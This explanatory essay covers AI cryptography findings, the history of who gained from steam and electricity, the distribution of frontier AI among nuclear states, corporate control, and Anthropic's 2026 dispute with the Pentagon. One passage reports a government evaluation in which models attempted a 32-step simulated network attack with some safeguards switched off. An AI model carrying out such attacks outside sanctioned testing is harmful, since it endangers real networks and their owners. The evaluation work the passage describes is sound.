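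Caputo, Pantazi and Kay (2026) report in *The world is not ending* that the warnings unsettled financial markets. On 5 December, OpenAI and Anthropic explained that, while testing unreleased models, each had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They had told the American government promptly and consulted it closely on what to disclose and when. They have restricted access to the findings and are not publishing their methods. The post-quantum standards do not share the weaknesses, which suggests that the problem lies in older public-key systems such as RSA or elliptic curves, a later relative of Diffie and Hellman's method. According to the timeline in Mowshowitz's *AI Makes Breakthroughs in Cryptography*, Google and Mozilla had announced on 3 December that they would move away from one widely used elliptic curve. But neither OpenAI nor Anthropic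 has confirmed which systems are weak.

So two private companies hold the new methods, and the American government knows at least what the methods threaten. Nobody has said publicly whether the NSA had already found the same weaknesses, as GCHQ had found public-key cryptography before Diffie and Hellman. The methods may not stay secret for long, since two companies found weaknesses independently within months and others are building similar models. Thieves might get the methods sooner, a risk CBS News raises.

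Cryptographers disagree about this secrecy. Chris Peikert of the University of Michigan wants AI companies to give academics access to their strongest models and to publish failed attacks as well as successful ones, so that outsiders can judge which systems to trust. The independent group of 21 cryptographers that reviewed Anthropic's papers, which includes Peikert, has also asked companies to share their findings. OpenAI and Anthropic agree that ciphers become trusted by surviving attempts to break them. But publishing a working attack before banks and governments have changed their systems would also give it to criminals.

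Anyone can adopt the new standards, so a small group's ability to break the old encryption will become less useful as people replace it. OpenAI and Anthropic plan to finish moving their own systems in the first half of 2027. Other organisations will take longer, because some encryption is built into equipment that stays in use for decades. Replacing encryption also doesn't protect messages that somebody has already copied, and the NSA says adversaries are storing encrypted data now to read once they can decrypt it.

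## Who gained from steam power and electricity

Britain tried to keep its new machines from spreading abroad. It banned skilled craftsmen from emigrating until 1824 and restricted exports of many machines until 1843. Neither rule worked well. Samuel Slater, who had learned cotton spinning as an apprentice in Derbyshire, sailed to America in 1789 and built copies of the spinning machines there, largely from memory.

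Steam power and electricity are general-purpose technologies, meaning that much of the economy uses them and they keep improving for decades. No government kept either to itself for long, and both eventually made most people in industrial countries richer. But some people gained much sooner than others, and many British workers waited decades to benefit.

### What inventors kept

James Watt patented his improved steam engine in 1769, and Parliament extended the patent to 1800. He and his partner, Matthew Boulton, typically charged customers a third of what they saved on coal compared with using an older engine. Customers kept the rest, and paid no royalty once the patent expired.

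Most innovators do much worse than Watt. Nordhaus (2005) concluded in *Schumpeterian Profits and the Alchemist Fallacy* that American producers captured only a tiny fraction of what society gained from new technology between 1948 and 2001. A 2004 version put their share at about 2.2 per cent.

William Nordhaus, an economist at Yale, reached this figure from national data on productivity, prices and profits. Fast productivity growth should raise profits if innovators keep the gains from better methods, or reduce prices if competition passes those gains on to customers. He found that nearly all of the gain went into lower prices. Innovators kept about 7 per cent of it at first, and he judged that they then lost about a fifth of their remaining extra profit each year as rivals copied them and patents expired.

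Suppose a new method saves $100 million a year. On these figures, the innovator earns $7 million in the first year, $5.6 million in the second and about $35 million in total, while everyone else goes on saving money for decades. Economists give less weight to later savings, which makes the innovator's share roughly 2.2 per cent of the total. If rivals never caught up, the innovator would keep 7 per cent.

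Even a small share can be a fortune, since 2.2 per cent of a trillion dollars is $22 billion. The average also doesn't show how innovators divide their share. Richard Arkwright became extremely rich from spinning machinery, while Samuel Crompton, who invented a better machine and never patented it, died poor. Thomas Edison lost control of his electrical business in 1892, when a merger backed by the banker J. P. Morgan created General Electric.

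The largest fortunes may go to people who invented nothing. *The Commanding Heights* (Manidis and Roberts, 2026), an essay partly about where to invest, points out that the men who made the great railway fortunes never built a locomotive. Nordhaus's figure excludes much of this money because he counted only the extra profit from being ahead of competitors. A mill owner who bought the same machines as everyone else could still earn a good return on them, and many in early industrial Britain did.

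### The handloom weavers

The first cotton-spinning machines created a great deal of work for weavers. In the early 1700s, spinning 100 pounds of cotton took more than 50,000 hours. By about 1795, it took only 300 on the newest machines. Many people who had spun at home lost that income, but all the cheap yarn still had to be woven by hand. By some accounts, a weaver in the 1780s and 1790s could earn 40 shillings in a four-day week.

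Their good fortune ended within a generation. Acemoglu and Johnson (2024), in *Learning from Ricardo and Thompson*, report that a handloom weaver's weekly pay fell from 240 pence in 1806 to 99 in 1820, while pay in cotton factories stayed at about 120. A parliamentary committee calculated how much flour, oatmeal, potatoes or meat a weaver's weekly income would buy. The average across the four foods fell from 281 pounds of food around 1800 to 103 pounds around 1820.

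Power looms, which wove cloth in factories, eventually destroyed handloom weaving, but they caused only part of the fall in weavers' pay. Britain had only about 2,400 power looms in 1813 and 14,150 in 1820, when it still had some 240,000 handloom weavers. Weaving at home was cheap to start and easy to learn, so people had crowded into it during the good years, and they then had few other jobs to go to. Many also disliked the factories, where employers set the hours and women and children did much of the work for less money.

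In 1821 the economist David Ricardo added a chapter to his main book saying he no longer believed that machinery would always help workers. MIT Stone Center (2026), summarizing Acemoglu and Johnson's work, attributes his change of mind to the collapse of the weavers' wages, though their paper only calls that explanation likely.

### Did wages lag behind output?

The weavers were unlucky, but British workers in general may also have waited a long time to share much in the gains. *Engels' pause* (Allen, 2009) estimates that output per worker rose by 46 per cent between 1780 and 1840, while real wages (adjusted for the cost of living) rose by only 12 per cent. Over the next 60 years, output per worker rose by 90 per cent and real wages by 123 per cent. Allen named the lag after Friedrich Engels, who described the misery of English factory towns in the 1840s.

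In Allen's account, owners of capital gained most during the pause. Their share of national income rose from about 20 per cent in the late eighteenth century to more than 40 per cent in the middle of the nineteenth. New machines made capital more profitable, and owners reinvested much of the profit in machines and buildings. By mid-century, capital per worker had grown enough for wages to begin rising along with output.

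Other historians dispute the numbers. Wage records from the period are patchy, and an estimate of real wages also depends on what workers bought and what it cost. *Slow Real Wage Growth During the Industrial Revolution* (Crafts 2020) compares the main estimates and corrects Allen's figure for output.

| Measure | Growth in Britain, 1780–1840 |
|---|---|
| Real wages, Charles Feinstein | 12% |
| Real wages, Feinstein's pay data with Allen's price index | 18% |
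| Real wages, Jane Humphries and Jacob Weisdorf | 35% |
| Real wages, Gregory Clark | 46.5% |
| Output per worker, Allen | 46% |
| Output per worker, Crafts's correction | 39% |

If Clark is right, there was no pause. Allen finds Clark's wage and output figures unconvincing, and Crafts also sees no good reason to prefer them. But Crafts rejects Allen's conclusion that profits grew at workers' expense, because Allen adjusted wages only for the prices of what workers bought. Crafts argues that measuring labour's share of national income requires using the prices of what the country produced.

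The difference matters because cotton cloth became much cheaper. If the price of cloth halves and the price of bread doesn't change, a mill owner who pays the same wage has to sell twice as much cloth to cover it, but a worker who spends that wage mostly on bread is hardly better off. Using prices for the whole economy's output, Crafts finds that labour's share rose slightly, from about 56 per cent in 1800 to 60 per cent in 1860. The share going to profits also rose, while the share going to landowners' rents fell. Some of the gain from British machinery must have gone to foreigners, who bought much of the cloth.

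Employers probably did not take as much from workers as Allen's figures suggest, but living standards still rose more slowly than output on the wage data that Allen and Crafts both prefer. Crafts finds it more striking that there was so little to share, since output per worker rose by only about 16 per cent in the 50 years to 1820. The population was also growing quickly, which in earlier centuries would have pushed wages down. But the weavers' losses appear in all the data.

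### Votes, unions and new jobs

Daron Acemoglu and Simon Johnson, who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in economics with James Robinson, argue that higher productivity doesn't automatically raise wages. They say employers need a reason to hire more people, which often comes from new kinds of work, and workers need enough power to demand a share of what they produce.

British workers had little power in the early nineteenth century. Less than 10 per cent of men could vote before 1832. Parliament banned unions from 1799 to 1824, and in 1812 it made breaking certain machines punishable by death. Employers in some areas agreed not to hire workers who had quit another mill, and the government did not stop them. In August 1819 perhaps 60,000 people gathered in Manchester to demand political reform, and cavalry charged the crowd, killing more than a dozen people.

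Acemoglu and Johnson say conditions changed after about 1850. Railways and heavy industry needed designers, repair workers, managers and clerks. More men gained the vote, and unions won the right to bargain over wages and conditions.

The dates only partly fit their argument. Historians largely agree that real wages were rising steadily by the late 1830s, but many working men in towns could not vote until 1867, and unions did not gain secure legal status until 1871. Politics therefore can't explain why wages began to rise, but new jobs and Allen's growing stock of capital might. Politics more plausibly explains why working conditions improved. An 1833 law barred children under nine from most textile mills, and an 1847 law limited women and teenagers in them to ten hours a day, changes that mill owners had not made on their own.

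### Why some countries gained more

A country can also grow powerful while many of its people stay poor, as Britain did when its weavers were going hungry. In *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024), Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, argues that a country rises by spreading a general-purpose technology through its whole economy. A common theory holds instead that it rises by dominating a new industry, such as cotton, steel or semiconductors, before anyone else.

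Cotton grew from 6 per cent of British exports in the mid-1780s to 42 per cent thirty years later. But the IMF's *Tomorrow's Electricity* (2024), a review of Ding's book, notes that textiles accounted for only a small part of Britain's later growth in productivity and income per person. Ding gives more weight to the use of machines in many industries. Britain had plenty of mechanics and engineers who could install, adapt and fix them. The political scientist Drezner (2025), also reviewing the book, credits British trade associations with supporting a large class of engineers.

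America's rise is a better test than Britain's of whether inventing machines or using them widely matters more, because Britain did both. In the late nineteenth century, Germany led in chemistry and had the best research universities. But the United States trained more ordinary mechanical engineers, and its manufacturers were better at using standard, interchangeable parts, so a new machine tool could spread quickly from gunmaking to the production of sewing machines and bicycles. Ding argues that these strengths mattered more than Germany's discoveries.

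Ding has only a few industrial revolutions to work with, and America had other advantages, including a huge home market, cheap land, and plenty of coal and oil. He has good evidence that inventing something first isn't enough, but his cases can't show how much of America's rise came from its engineers.

Diego Comin and Martí Mestieri followed 25 technologies over two centuries, in many more countries, in *If Technology Has Arrived Everywhere, Why Has Income Diverged?* (2018). They measured how long each country took to start using a technology after its invention, and how heavily people used it once it had arrived. Poor countries have largely caught up in how soon they start using new technologies. Steamships took more than a century on average to reach a new country, while mobile phones took less than two decades. But the gap in how heavily rich and poor countries use new technologies has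 grown.

In their model, late arrival explains much of why incomes diverged in the nineteenth century, and lighter use explains the divergence in the twentieth. Low incomes could also be part of the reason for lighter use, since poor people buy fewer of most things. The distinction between arrival and use is still useful, because nearly every country has had power stations for generations, yet more than 600 million people have no electricity at home. A list of countries that have a technology is therefore a poor guide to who benefits from it.

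### Rebuilding the factory

Rich countries also took a long time to use electricity well. Edison opened a power station in New York in 1882, but around 1900 electric motors supplied only about 5 per cent of the mechanical power in American factories. They did not pass half until around 1920. The economic historian Paul David explained the delay in *The Dynamo and the Computer* (1990).

In a steam-powered factory, one large engine turned a long metal shaft below the ceiling, and leather belts carried power from the shaft to each machine. Machines had to stand where the belts could reach them. Owners often built several storeys to keep everything close to the engine. The whole system turned even if only one machine was working.

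At first many owners replaced the steam engine with a large electric motor and kept the shafts and belts, which saved some fuel but changed little else. The big gains came from giving every machine its own small motor. Managers could then arrange machines in the order of the work, switch off idle ones and move to cheaper single-storey buildings. This required a new factory and engineers who understood the new layout, and it made little sense to scrap a steam-powered building that still worked. Productivity in American manufacturing finally grew very fast in the 1920s, and David linked about half of the speed-up to electric motors.

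In the mid-1930s only about one American farm in ten had electricity, because private power companies saw little profit in running miles of wire to a few customers. In 1935 the federal government set up an agency that lent money to farmers' cooperatives to build their own lines. By the early 1950s about nine farms in ten had electricity.

### How AI could differ

Good Authority's *Who will win the AI race?* (2025), an interview with Ding, applies his argument to the rivalry between the United States and China. In his view, the country that uses AI throughout its economy should gain more than the one that builds the best model. If he is right, a government that hoards AI to keep control of it would give up much of the benefit.

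AI could spread faster than steam or electricity did, because most offices already have computers and an internet connection. Companies still have to reorganise their work around it, as factories did around motors, and that may again take longer than buying the technology. Rapid adoption can also hurt workers. In Britain, new jobs, schools, unions and labour laws took decades to develop, while the weavers lost half their real income in 14 years. If AI takes over existing jobs quickly and new ones appear slowly, more people could lose income as the weavers did.

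The supply of AI is also more concentrated than the supply of electricity was. An American factory in 1900 could buy its own generator, and local power companies could not expand into their customers' businesses. States began setting electricity prices in 1907 because these companies had local monopolies. A company that runs a frontier AI model can sell access worldwide, refuse to serve a customer or use the model to compete with them. In *Concentrating Intelligence* (2025), Anton Korinek and Jai Vipra argue that the market favours a few large suppliers because training a model is expensive and serving one more user is cheap.

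Having few suppliers does not by itself mean high profits. Manidis and Roberts expect each new frontier model to become a commodity within months, so the extra profit from building it would disappear even faster than in Nordhaus's estimate. They think lasting wealth will go to whoever controls the scarce things that AI must pass through to reach users. This is a prediction by two essayists, not an economic finding, but railways and electricity both offer examples. Nordhaus's 2.2 per cent would be a poor guide to AI if a few companies could keep their lead or own such a bottleneck.

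AI would differ most from steam and electricity if it could do nearly any job. Steam and electricity replaced particular kinds of work, and growing industries still needed people for everything the machines could not do. Ricardo wrote in a letter in 1821 that if machines could do all the work, "there would be no demand for labor". In *We Won't Be Missed* (2025), the Yale economist Pascual Restrepo assumes that computers can do all economically valuable work if there are enough of them. In his model, as computing power grows, nobody pays a worker more than it costs to have a computer do the same job, and labour's share of national income falls towards zero. Nearly all income then goes to the owners of the computers.

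That assumption may not hold, and AI could also make workers more valuable. Acemoglu and Johnson think it could give people better information for solving problems, such as helping an electrician diagnose an unfamiliar fault. They think companies and governments can choose to use AI this way, but they see signs that businesses have mostly used it to automate work and monitor employees. According to Knowable Magazine, they want governments to intervene with new policies and retraining. The MIT Shaping the Future of Work Initiative, which the two economists help direct, adds that even if AI creates new tasks, workers will need political and bargaining power to get their share. British workers eventually gained some of that power by striking, but a strike puts much less pressure on an employer who can run the business without them.

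## Who holds frontier AI in 2026, compared with the nuclear-armed states

Two countries have most of the world's powerful AI, and both have nuclear weapons. The other seven nuclear-armed states are far behind, and some have no notable AI developer.

Compute is the easiest part of a country's AI capacity to count. Epoch AI, a research organisation, uses customs records to estimate where AI chips end up. According to its *Geopolitics of AI*, 72 per cent of AI compute since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10 per cent to China, including chips that China makes itself. The other seven nuclear-armed states share the remaining 18 per cent with the rest of the world.

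| State | Leading AI developers | Share of AI compute | Distance from the frontier |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, xAI, Meta | 72% | Leads |
| China | DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot AI | About 10% | Months behind |
| France | Mistral AI | Small | Probably a year or more behind |
| United Kingdom | Google DeepMind, which is American-owned | Small | At the frontier through Google, far behind otherwise |
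| India | Sarvam AI | Small | Far behind |
| Israel | AI21 Labs | Small | Far behind |
| Russia | Sberbank, Yandex | Very small | Far behind |
| Pakistan | None of note | Negligible | No frontier developer |
| North Korea | None known | Negligible | No frontier developer |

The distances are rough judgements, because countries at the bottom of the table release few models that anyone can compare with the best.

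China is the only country besides the United States with several companies near the frontier. Woodward and Rogoyski (2026), in *Sovereign by necessity*, describe a test by British and American government institutes in which models attempted a 32-step attack on a simulated company network. On average, Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, reached step 17 and the leading American models reached step 28.5, though the testers had switched off some of the American models' safeguards.

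China's main weakness is chips. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei, the leading Chinese chip designer, will produce less than 4 per cent as much AI compute in 2026 as Nvidia, the American company that dominates the market. China's six leading AI firms earn only about a tenth as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic combined, so they have less to spend. However, the Federal Reserve (2026) warns that counts of Chinese computing clusters include only systems that researchers can verify, so the true totals could be higher.

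Smuggling has narrowed the gap too. Epoch AI estimates that by the end of 2025 smugglers had brought China computing power equal to about 660,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips (plausible range 290,000 to 1.6 million), roughly a third of the country's total. Governments have been much worse at guarding chips than at guarding uranium and plutonium. No known seizure of smuggled uranium or plutonium has contained enough for a bomb.

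### The other seven

*The AI Diffusion Framework*, from the Washington research institute CSIS, names China, France, the United Kingdom and the United States as examples of the few countries where leading AI research takes place. The Non-Proliferation Treaty recognises all four as nuclear powers. This seems to strongly support an overlap between nuclear states and AI leaders, though Britain's place on the list owes much to Google DeepMind, a London laboratory that Google has owned since 2014. Britain doesn't have the chips to match its researchers. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) gives it a marginal role in large AI systems, alongside Germany and Japan.

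France and India plan to catch up in chips. In 2025 Epoch AI listed a planned French site for Mistral with about 500,000 chips, due in 2028, and one of similar size that Reliance Industries wants to open in India in 2027. The French site would have the computing power of about 1.3 million H100s, nearly 8 per cent of the world total of 17.1 million given in Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026). Its share in 2028 would be much smaller, because the computing power of the chips sold each quarter has been growing about 2.5-fold a year, according to Epoch AI's *AI chips*.

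In June 2026 Britain and France also found that being nuclear-armed American allies did not protect their access to AI. The US Commerce Department told Anthropic to get a licence before letting any foreign person use its Mythos and Fable models. Woodward and Rogoyski note that the order at first made no exceptions for allies. Anthropic could not sort its customers by nationality at short notice, so it turned the models off for everyone. The French president, Emmanuel Macron, warned that European governments could not build on models that might disappear overnight. International customers got the more widely used model back on 1 July.

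Russia has thousands of warheads but can't make advanced chips, and sanctions since 2022 have stopped it from buying them legally. Yandex's Chervonenkis, the most powerful Russian machine to have appeared on the public Top500 list of supercomputers, has 1,592 Nvidia chips bought before the sanctions. Elon Musk's xAI planned to put 550,000 newer Nvidia chips in a single American data centre, Colossus 2. In 2025 Yandex began training one of its main models from weights that Alibaba had published, so even a leading Russian developer depended partly on Chinese work.

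Pakistan has no well-known AI developer. In 2025 its government set aside 2,000 megawatts of electricity for bitcoin mining and AI data centres, but it would still have to import the chips and find people who can train large models. North Koreans mostly use other countries' AI. Anthropic reported in August 2025 that North Korean workers had used Claude to get and keep remote jobs at American technology companies.

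North Korea may be limited more by access to chips than by money. The FBI blamed it for stealing about $1.5 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Bybit in February 2025, enough to buy 50,000 chips at $30,000 each, but no large supplier can legally sell them to North Korea. A poor country can remain a nuclear power with old technology, since a warhead design from 2006 can still destroy a city. To stay at the AI frontier, it would have to keep buying chips and training new models, because a model from 2024 is already far behind.

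The poor nuclear powers have not obtained frontier AI, and neither have Japan and Germany, which are rich but have no nuclear weapons. The United States and China, which lead in AI, are both very large economies. Together they produce more than two-fifths of the world's output, and both have huge home markets and many engineers. Five of the world's seven largest economies have nuclear weapons, so if the two leaders in AI had been picked at random from those seven, there would have been a nearly even chance (10 in 21) that both would be nuclear-armed. The fact that both leaders have nuclear weapons is therefore weak evidence that the weapons had anything to do with their lead in AI.

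### Countries that supply the industry

Taiwan has no nuclear weapons, but the AI industry depends on it because one Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes almost every leading AI chip. Epoch AI tracks the three scarcest components: advanced wafers and the packaging that joins processors to memory, both from TSMC, and the memory itself. CNAS's *American AI Companies Can't Get Enough Chips* (2026) finds that chip production now limits how fast companies can add compute. A shutdown at TSMC would soon affect nearly every frontier developer.

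Taiwan would find it hard to use this power against a large country. It relies on the United States for protection from China, and its economy relies on selling chips. In September 2025 it restricted chip exports to South Africa in a dispute over the status of its office there, then suspended the restrictions within days. TSMC complied in November 2024 when Washington ordered it to stop making advanced AI chips for Chinese customers. An invasion or blockade could cut off supplies whatever Taiwan wanted. Epoch AI estimates that China is 2.7 times as exposed to chip shortages as the United States, which gives Beijing some reason for caution.

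The Netherlands has a comparable monopoly. Only the Dutch company ASML makes the machines that TSMC uses to print its finest circuits with extreme ultraviolet light. Since 2019 the Dutch government, under pressure from American officials, has not allowed ASML to send one to China. Because the machines contain American parts, the United States could probably block sales even if the Dutch government changed its policy.

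South Korea's SK Hynix and Samsung make most of the high-bandwidth memory that AI chips need, and the American firm Micron makes most of the rest. China badly needs this memory. Epoch AI thinks that without foreign supplies, Huawei's output of AI compute could fall to around 1 per cent of Nvidia's by 2028. But the main ban on selling the memory to China is again American. In December 2024 the Commerce Department applied its export rules to Korean memory because the factories use American technology.

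The Gulf states offer electricity, land and money. The United Arab Emirates plans a five-gigawatt data-centre campus near Abu Dhabi, and Emirati and Qatari state funds have invested in American AI companies. A Gulf government could withhold money or delay construction, which would hurt companies that need to grow fast. But it can't get the best chips without American permission, and American companies will help operate the Emirati campus. A war could also interrupt construction. In April 2026 Epoch AI judged that a long crisis in the Strait of Hormuz could slow data-centre expansion and disrupt Gulf investment, though it probably would not derail the global build-out.

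A government that pays for a data centre at home may still share control of it with the American government. *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute* (Richardson, Yi and colleagues, 2025) covers 775 data-centre projects outside the United States. American companies operated 48 per cent of them by value and Chinese companies 5 per cent, though the researchers could not identify an operator for another 36 per cent. Both the American and Chinese governments can order their own companies to hand over data stored abroad.

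Belgium could bargain over its Congolese uranium in the 1940s, but that did not make it a nuclear power. The AI suppliers should have more leverage than Belgium did, because other countries also had uranium ore, while nobody yet has a substitute for ASML's machines.

### Who controls the American companies

In the United States, private companies own nearly all AI compute. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held 71 per cent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63 per cent in early 2024, according to Epoch AI. OpenAI and Anthropic rent most of the compute they use.

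| Company | Who chooses the board | Possible check |
|---|---|---|
| xAI, part of SpaceX | Elon Musk, with 85.1% of the votes | Courts, regulators and lenders |
| Meta | Mark Zuckerberg, with about 61% of the votes | Courts, regulators and lenders |
| Google, part of Alphabet | Larry Page and Sergey Brin, with just over half the votes together | The two founders could disagree |
| OpenAI | The non-profit OpenAI Foundation | The foundation can dismiss directors |
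| Anthropic | The Long-Term Benefit Trust can elect a majority | A large enough majority of shareholders can dissolve the trust |

Musk, Zuckerberg, Page and Brin keep control through special shares, which usually carry ten votes each. If a company has 100 shares and its founder holds ten of these special ones, the founder has 100 votes and can outvote the investors who own the other 90 shares, which carry one vote each.

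Of the leaders in the table, Musk has the firmest control over his company. He merged xAI into SpaceX early in 2026. Axios' *Elon Musk's SpaceX IPO filing is out* (2026) reports his share of the votes from the filing. SpaceX's *S-1/A*, a later version of the filing, states that he can elect most of the board through one class of shares and that the company will use exemptions from some of Nasdaq's corporate governance rules. SpaceX also supplies compute to a competitor, Anthropic, which has agreed to pay $1.25 billion a month. That is $15 billion a year, compared with the merged business's total revenue of $18.7 billion in 2025.

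OpenAI and Anthropic gave bodies with a public mission a say in choosing their directors. When OpenAI reorganised as a for-profit company in October 2025, its foundation kept 26 per cent of the shares and the right to appoint and remove directors. Whitehead, in *The IPO wave will enshrine the AI gods' control over the future*, points out that many of the same people sit on the boards of both the foundation and the company, and that many joined after Sam Altman returned as chief executive. She concludes that power increasingly lies with him. When the board dismissed him in 2023, a staff revolt brought him back, which showed that a board's legal right to dismiss him could have little practical effect.

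At Anthropic, the trust is meant to let independent trustees elect most directors. Whitehead notes that the trustees serve one-year terms and must consult the chief executive about new appointments. She believes that the founders and the main investors, Amazon and Google, keep the final say. She may overstate the investors' power, since court documents reported in 2025 showed that Google owned about 14 per cent of Anthropic but had no voting rights and no seat on the board. Neither company's arrangement has yet faced a serious conflict between the company's mission and its investors' financial interests.

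Perhaps a few dozen people, counting directors and trustees, can choose who runs the five companies, and the public elects none of them. Presidents can still overrule them, as the June order to Anthropic showed, but that order restricted who could use two models and did not let the government decide what Anthropic would build next.

### How Chinese companies answer to the party

China's leading AI companies are also mostly private. Liang Wenfeng, who made his money in a hedge fund, founded and controls DeepSeek. Investors around the world own shares in Alibaba. But the Communist Party has several ways to influence these companies that no American party has.

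Chinese law requires companies to let Communist Party members form a branch at work. State bodies have bought "golden shares", stakes of about 1 per cent, in subsidiaries of some internet companies, including ByteDance, the owner of TikTok. The ByteDance stake came with a seat on the subsidiary's board. A 2017 law obliges organisations to support intelligence work. Since 2023, companies have had to register chatbots with the internet regulator before offering them to the public.

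Informal pressure probably matters more. In November 2020 Chinese regulators stopped the financial company Ant Group from selling shares worth more than $34 billion, less than two weeks after its founder, Jack Ma, criticised them in a speech. In 2025 the Wall Street Journal reported that the authorities had told leading AI entrepreneurs and researchers to avoid travelling to the United States. Executives who have seen these things happen may do what the government wants without being ordered to.

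Chinese AI companies still make many decisions for themselves. They have often preferred Nvidia's chips when Beijing wanted them to buy Chinese ones, and they spend most of their money on products that ordinary customers will pay for. The party can stop them from doing almost anything it dislikes, but officials don't necessarily design the models or choose the research.

### AI companies in the weapons laboratories

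Three American laboratories do most of the scientific work on nuclear weapons. Los Alamos and Lawrence Livermore design the nuclear parts of warheads, and Sandia designs most of the other parts. The government owns all three and pays contractors to run them, much as it paid DuPont to run Hanford.

In January 2025 OpenAI agreed to install one of its models on Venado, a supercomputer at Los Alamos that researchers from all three laboratories can use. OpenAI said the work would include basic science, cybersecurity and efforts to reduce the risk of nuclear war. Los Alamos later moved Venado to a classified network, where weapons scientists can use the model on secret material. Lawrence Livermore made Anthropic's Claude available to about 10,000 staff in July 2025. In December, 24 organisations, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI, signed agreements to work on the Genesis Mission, a government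 plan to use AI for research, most of it civilian, across the national laboratories.

Anthropic also works with the National Nuclear Security Administration, the agency in charge of the weapons laboratories, to stop Claude from helping people build a nuclear bomb. A company would find this hard to do alone because the Atomic Energy Act keeps secret many of the facts it would need to test for. The agency's experts tested Claude and gave Anthropic a list of warning signs. Anthropic then built a filter to tell dangerous nuclear questions from harmless ones, such as a student's question about reactors. The filter was 96 per cent accurate in early tests.

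Other nuclear powers have similar links. In January 2026 the French armed forces ministry announced an agreement with Mistral that is also open to the CEA, which designs French warheads. In 2023 the Wall Street Journal found that China's nuclear weapons academy had bought Intel and Nvidia chips at least a dozen times since 2020, despite a 1997 American ban. C4ADS (2026), an American group that investigates illicit trade, traced more recent purchases of restricted Nvidia chips and found that most of the buyers had ties to the Chinese government and its defence industry. Chinese weapons researchers obtained these chips against American rules, so the purchases gave Beijing no control over Nvidia.

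A laboratory that uses a company's model doesn't control the company. Los Alamos obtained a product that OpenAI had already developed with private money for other customers. OpenAI owns the design, sells the same technology to millions of people and can refuse to supply the next version. The government had much more control over Hanford, which it owned and could keep running after DuPont left.

OpenAI doesn't control the laboratory either. Once it has installed a model on a classified machine, it can't monitor every question or shut the model down from its own offices, so it has to rely on its contract and on staff with security clearances. The sharpest disagreement about who sets the terms has come from the Pentagon, in its 2026 dispute with Anthropic, rather than from the laboratories.

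The laboratories also have much less computing power than the companies that supply them. Livermore's El Capitan, which the government built mainly to simulate nuclear weapons, was the world's fastest scientific supercomputer when it opened. It has about 44,000 AI-capable chips, less than a tenth of the number planned for Colossus 2. Kim (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Governance Vacuum*, notes that industry produced nearly 90 per cent of the notable AI models of 2024. She contrasts this with the early internet, whose foundations the government paid for and helped to design.

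### What the overlap supports

Both countries with frontier AI developers of their own have nuclear weapons, but the other seven nuclear-armed states have no such developers. The claim that the same states will hold both technologies is therefore only partly right.

The evidence is weaker that the same people will control both nuclear weapons and frontier AI. In the United States, the president can order a nuclear launch but can't tell Google what to train. Google's executives decide that, and they have no authority over warheads. China comes closer, because the party's top leaders command the nuclear forces and can make any AI company obey them.

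The table best fits the claim that AI will belong to a different but similarly small group. Two countries have more than four-fifths of the compute, five companies own most of it, and Musk, Zuckerberg, Page and Brin control three of the five leading American developers. These figures cover only who builds and owns frontier AI. Far more people use AI than will ever have a say over a nuclear weapon, and anyone with enough hardware can run Chinese open-weight models that are months behind the leading American ones.

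## Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon

In February 2026 the Pentagon gave Anthropic three days to drop two limits on how the military could use its Claude models. Anthropic refused, and the government tried to bar it from all federal work. By late November the company was still refusing. It had won one lawsuit over the ban and lost another, and the Pentagon had not forced it to supply anything on new terms.

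### The contract and the two limits

American defence and intelligence agencies began using Claude in 2024. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) sets out the undisputed history. Anthropic passed an 18-month security check for classified work, and in July 2025 it won a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. Anthropic's terms for the military were already looser than those for ordinary customers. The Pentagon could use Claude to analyse foreign intelligence and for offensive cyber operations, but not for mass surveillance of Americans or for lethal autonomous warfare, in which weapons attack people without a human deciding that they should.

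These limits existed only in the contract. Like OpenAI at Los Alamos, Anthropic couldn't monitor or switch off a model running on the government's machines. If an officer had broken the terms, the company would probably have found out from a journalist or a whistleblower, if at all.

In autumn 2025 the Pentagon, which now calls itself the Department of War, asked for a new contract that allowed "all lawful uses". In January 2026 Pete Hegseth, who runs the department, ordered officials to put similar wording into all its AI contracts. Anthropic gave up most of its remaining restrictions but kept those two.

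Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, explained why in emails to Emil Michael, the under secretary who was negotiating for the Pentagon. He thought Claude was not yet reliable enough for autonomous killing, an objection that would weaken as models improved. His other objection, which better models would strengthen, was that AI made possible new kinds of surveillance that lawmakers had not anticipated.

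### From ultimatum to appeal

At a meeting with Amodei on 24 February, Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns understandable, but said other suppliers had never raised them. He said that if Anthropic did not accept the new terms by 5 p.m. on 27 February, he would label it a supply-chain risk, or he might use the Defense Production Act to make it provide Claude without the limits. Judge Rita Lin later pointed out that he was threatening to treat the company both as a danger to national security and as essential.

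On 26 February Amodei said publicly that Anthropic "cannot in good conscience" agree. The next afternoon President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, though departments that depended on it had six months to do so. About an hour later Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do any business with Anthropic.

Hegseth's order was potentially the most damaging because Anthropic's main investors, Amazon and Google, also work for the military. Read literally, the order would have made them choose between Anthropic and the Pentagon. Government lawyers later conceded that no law allowed it.

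On 3 March Hegseth formally designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk under two laws. Michael emailed Amodei the next day that they were "very close" to a deal, but they did not reach one. Anthropic sued on 9 March, in San Francisco over one designation and in Washington over the other.

On 26 March, Lin, who heard the San Francisco case, suspended the designation challenged there, along with Trump's and Hegseth's wider orders. On 8 April, the Washington appeals court refused to suspend the other designation. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the appeals judges thought financial harm to one company mattered less than the risk of courts managing the military's AI supply while the United States was fighting Iran.

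On 27 August Lin ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims. She found that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing the company for criticising it, and had given the company no chance to respond beforehand. The law at issue covers the risk that an "adversary" will sabotage a military system. Michael had warned that Anthropic might disable Claude in the middle of an operation, but the government dropped that claim once the company explained that it had no access to installed models. Lin saw no reason to think that Anthropic would sabotage anything.

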